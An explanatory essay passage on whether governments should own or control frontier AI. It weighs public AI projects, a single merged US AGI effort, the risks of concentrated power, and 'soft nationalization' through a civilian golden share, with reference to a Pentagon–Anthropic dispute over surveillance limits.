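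In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal make the more modest proposal that the government build and run its own AI alongside private companies, so that it doesn't depend on a few contractors with their own interests. If the Pentagon had had a good model of its own, it would have had less reason to fight Anthropic. But good models are expensive. Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, was far less capable than the best commercial models.

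The main objection to state control is that governments already have armies and police. A company with a powerful model still has to obey the law, while a government with the same model could use it to enforce the law, watch its critics and fight. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organization Forethought, considers whether the United States should merge its developers' efforts. It concludes that this would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A single project would end the race between American companies, but it might intensify the race with China. It would also remove the rivals who could expose or resist an abuse of power, such as an AI-enabled coup.

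Public ownership would also make the government both the operator and the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted American nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that the commission put promotion ahead of safety.

Supporters reply that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. This argument is strong for decisions that voters can see but much weaker for secret ones, and a military AI project would be largely secret. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, yet Truman learned the details only after he became president in 1945. The argument also depends on elections staying fair when the government running them controls the most capable AI.

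The dispute over Claude supports arguments both for and against state control. The public never voted for Anthropic's limits on surveillance and can't vote to change them. But the limits existed only because the company was separate from the government. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have replaced Amodei for objecting.

Convergence Analysis, a think tank, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government was more likely to gain control of AI companies piece by piece than to buy them. Congress could then choose which powers the government gains. For example, it could give a civilian agency a golden share in each developer, with the right to stop a release but not to use the model or direct the staff. This would avoid adding to the military's power, but the agency's independence would depend on how easily the president could dismiss its leaders.
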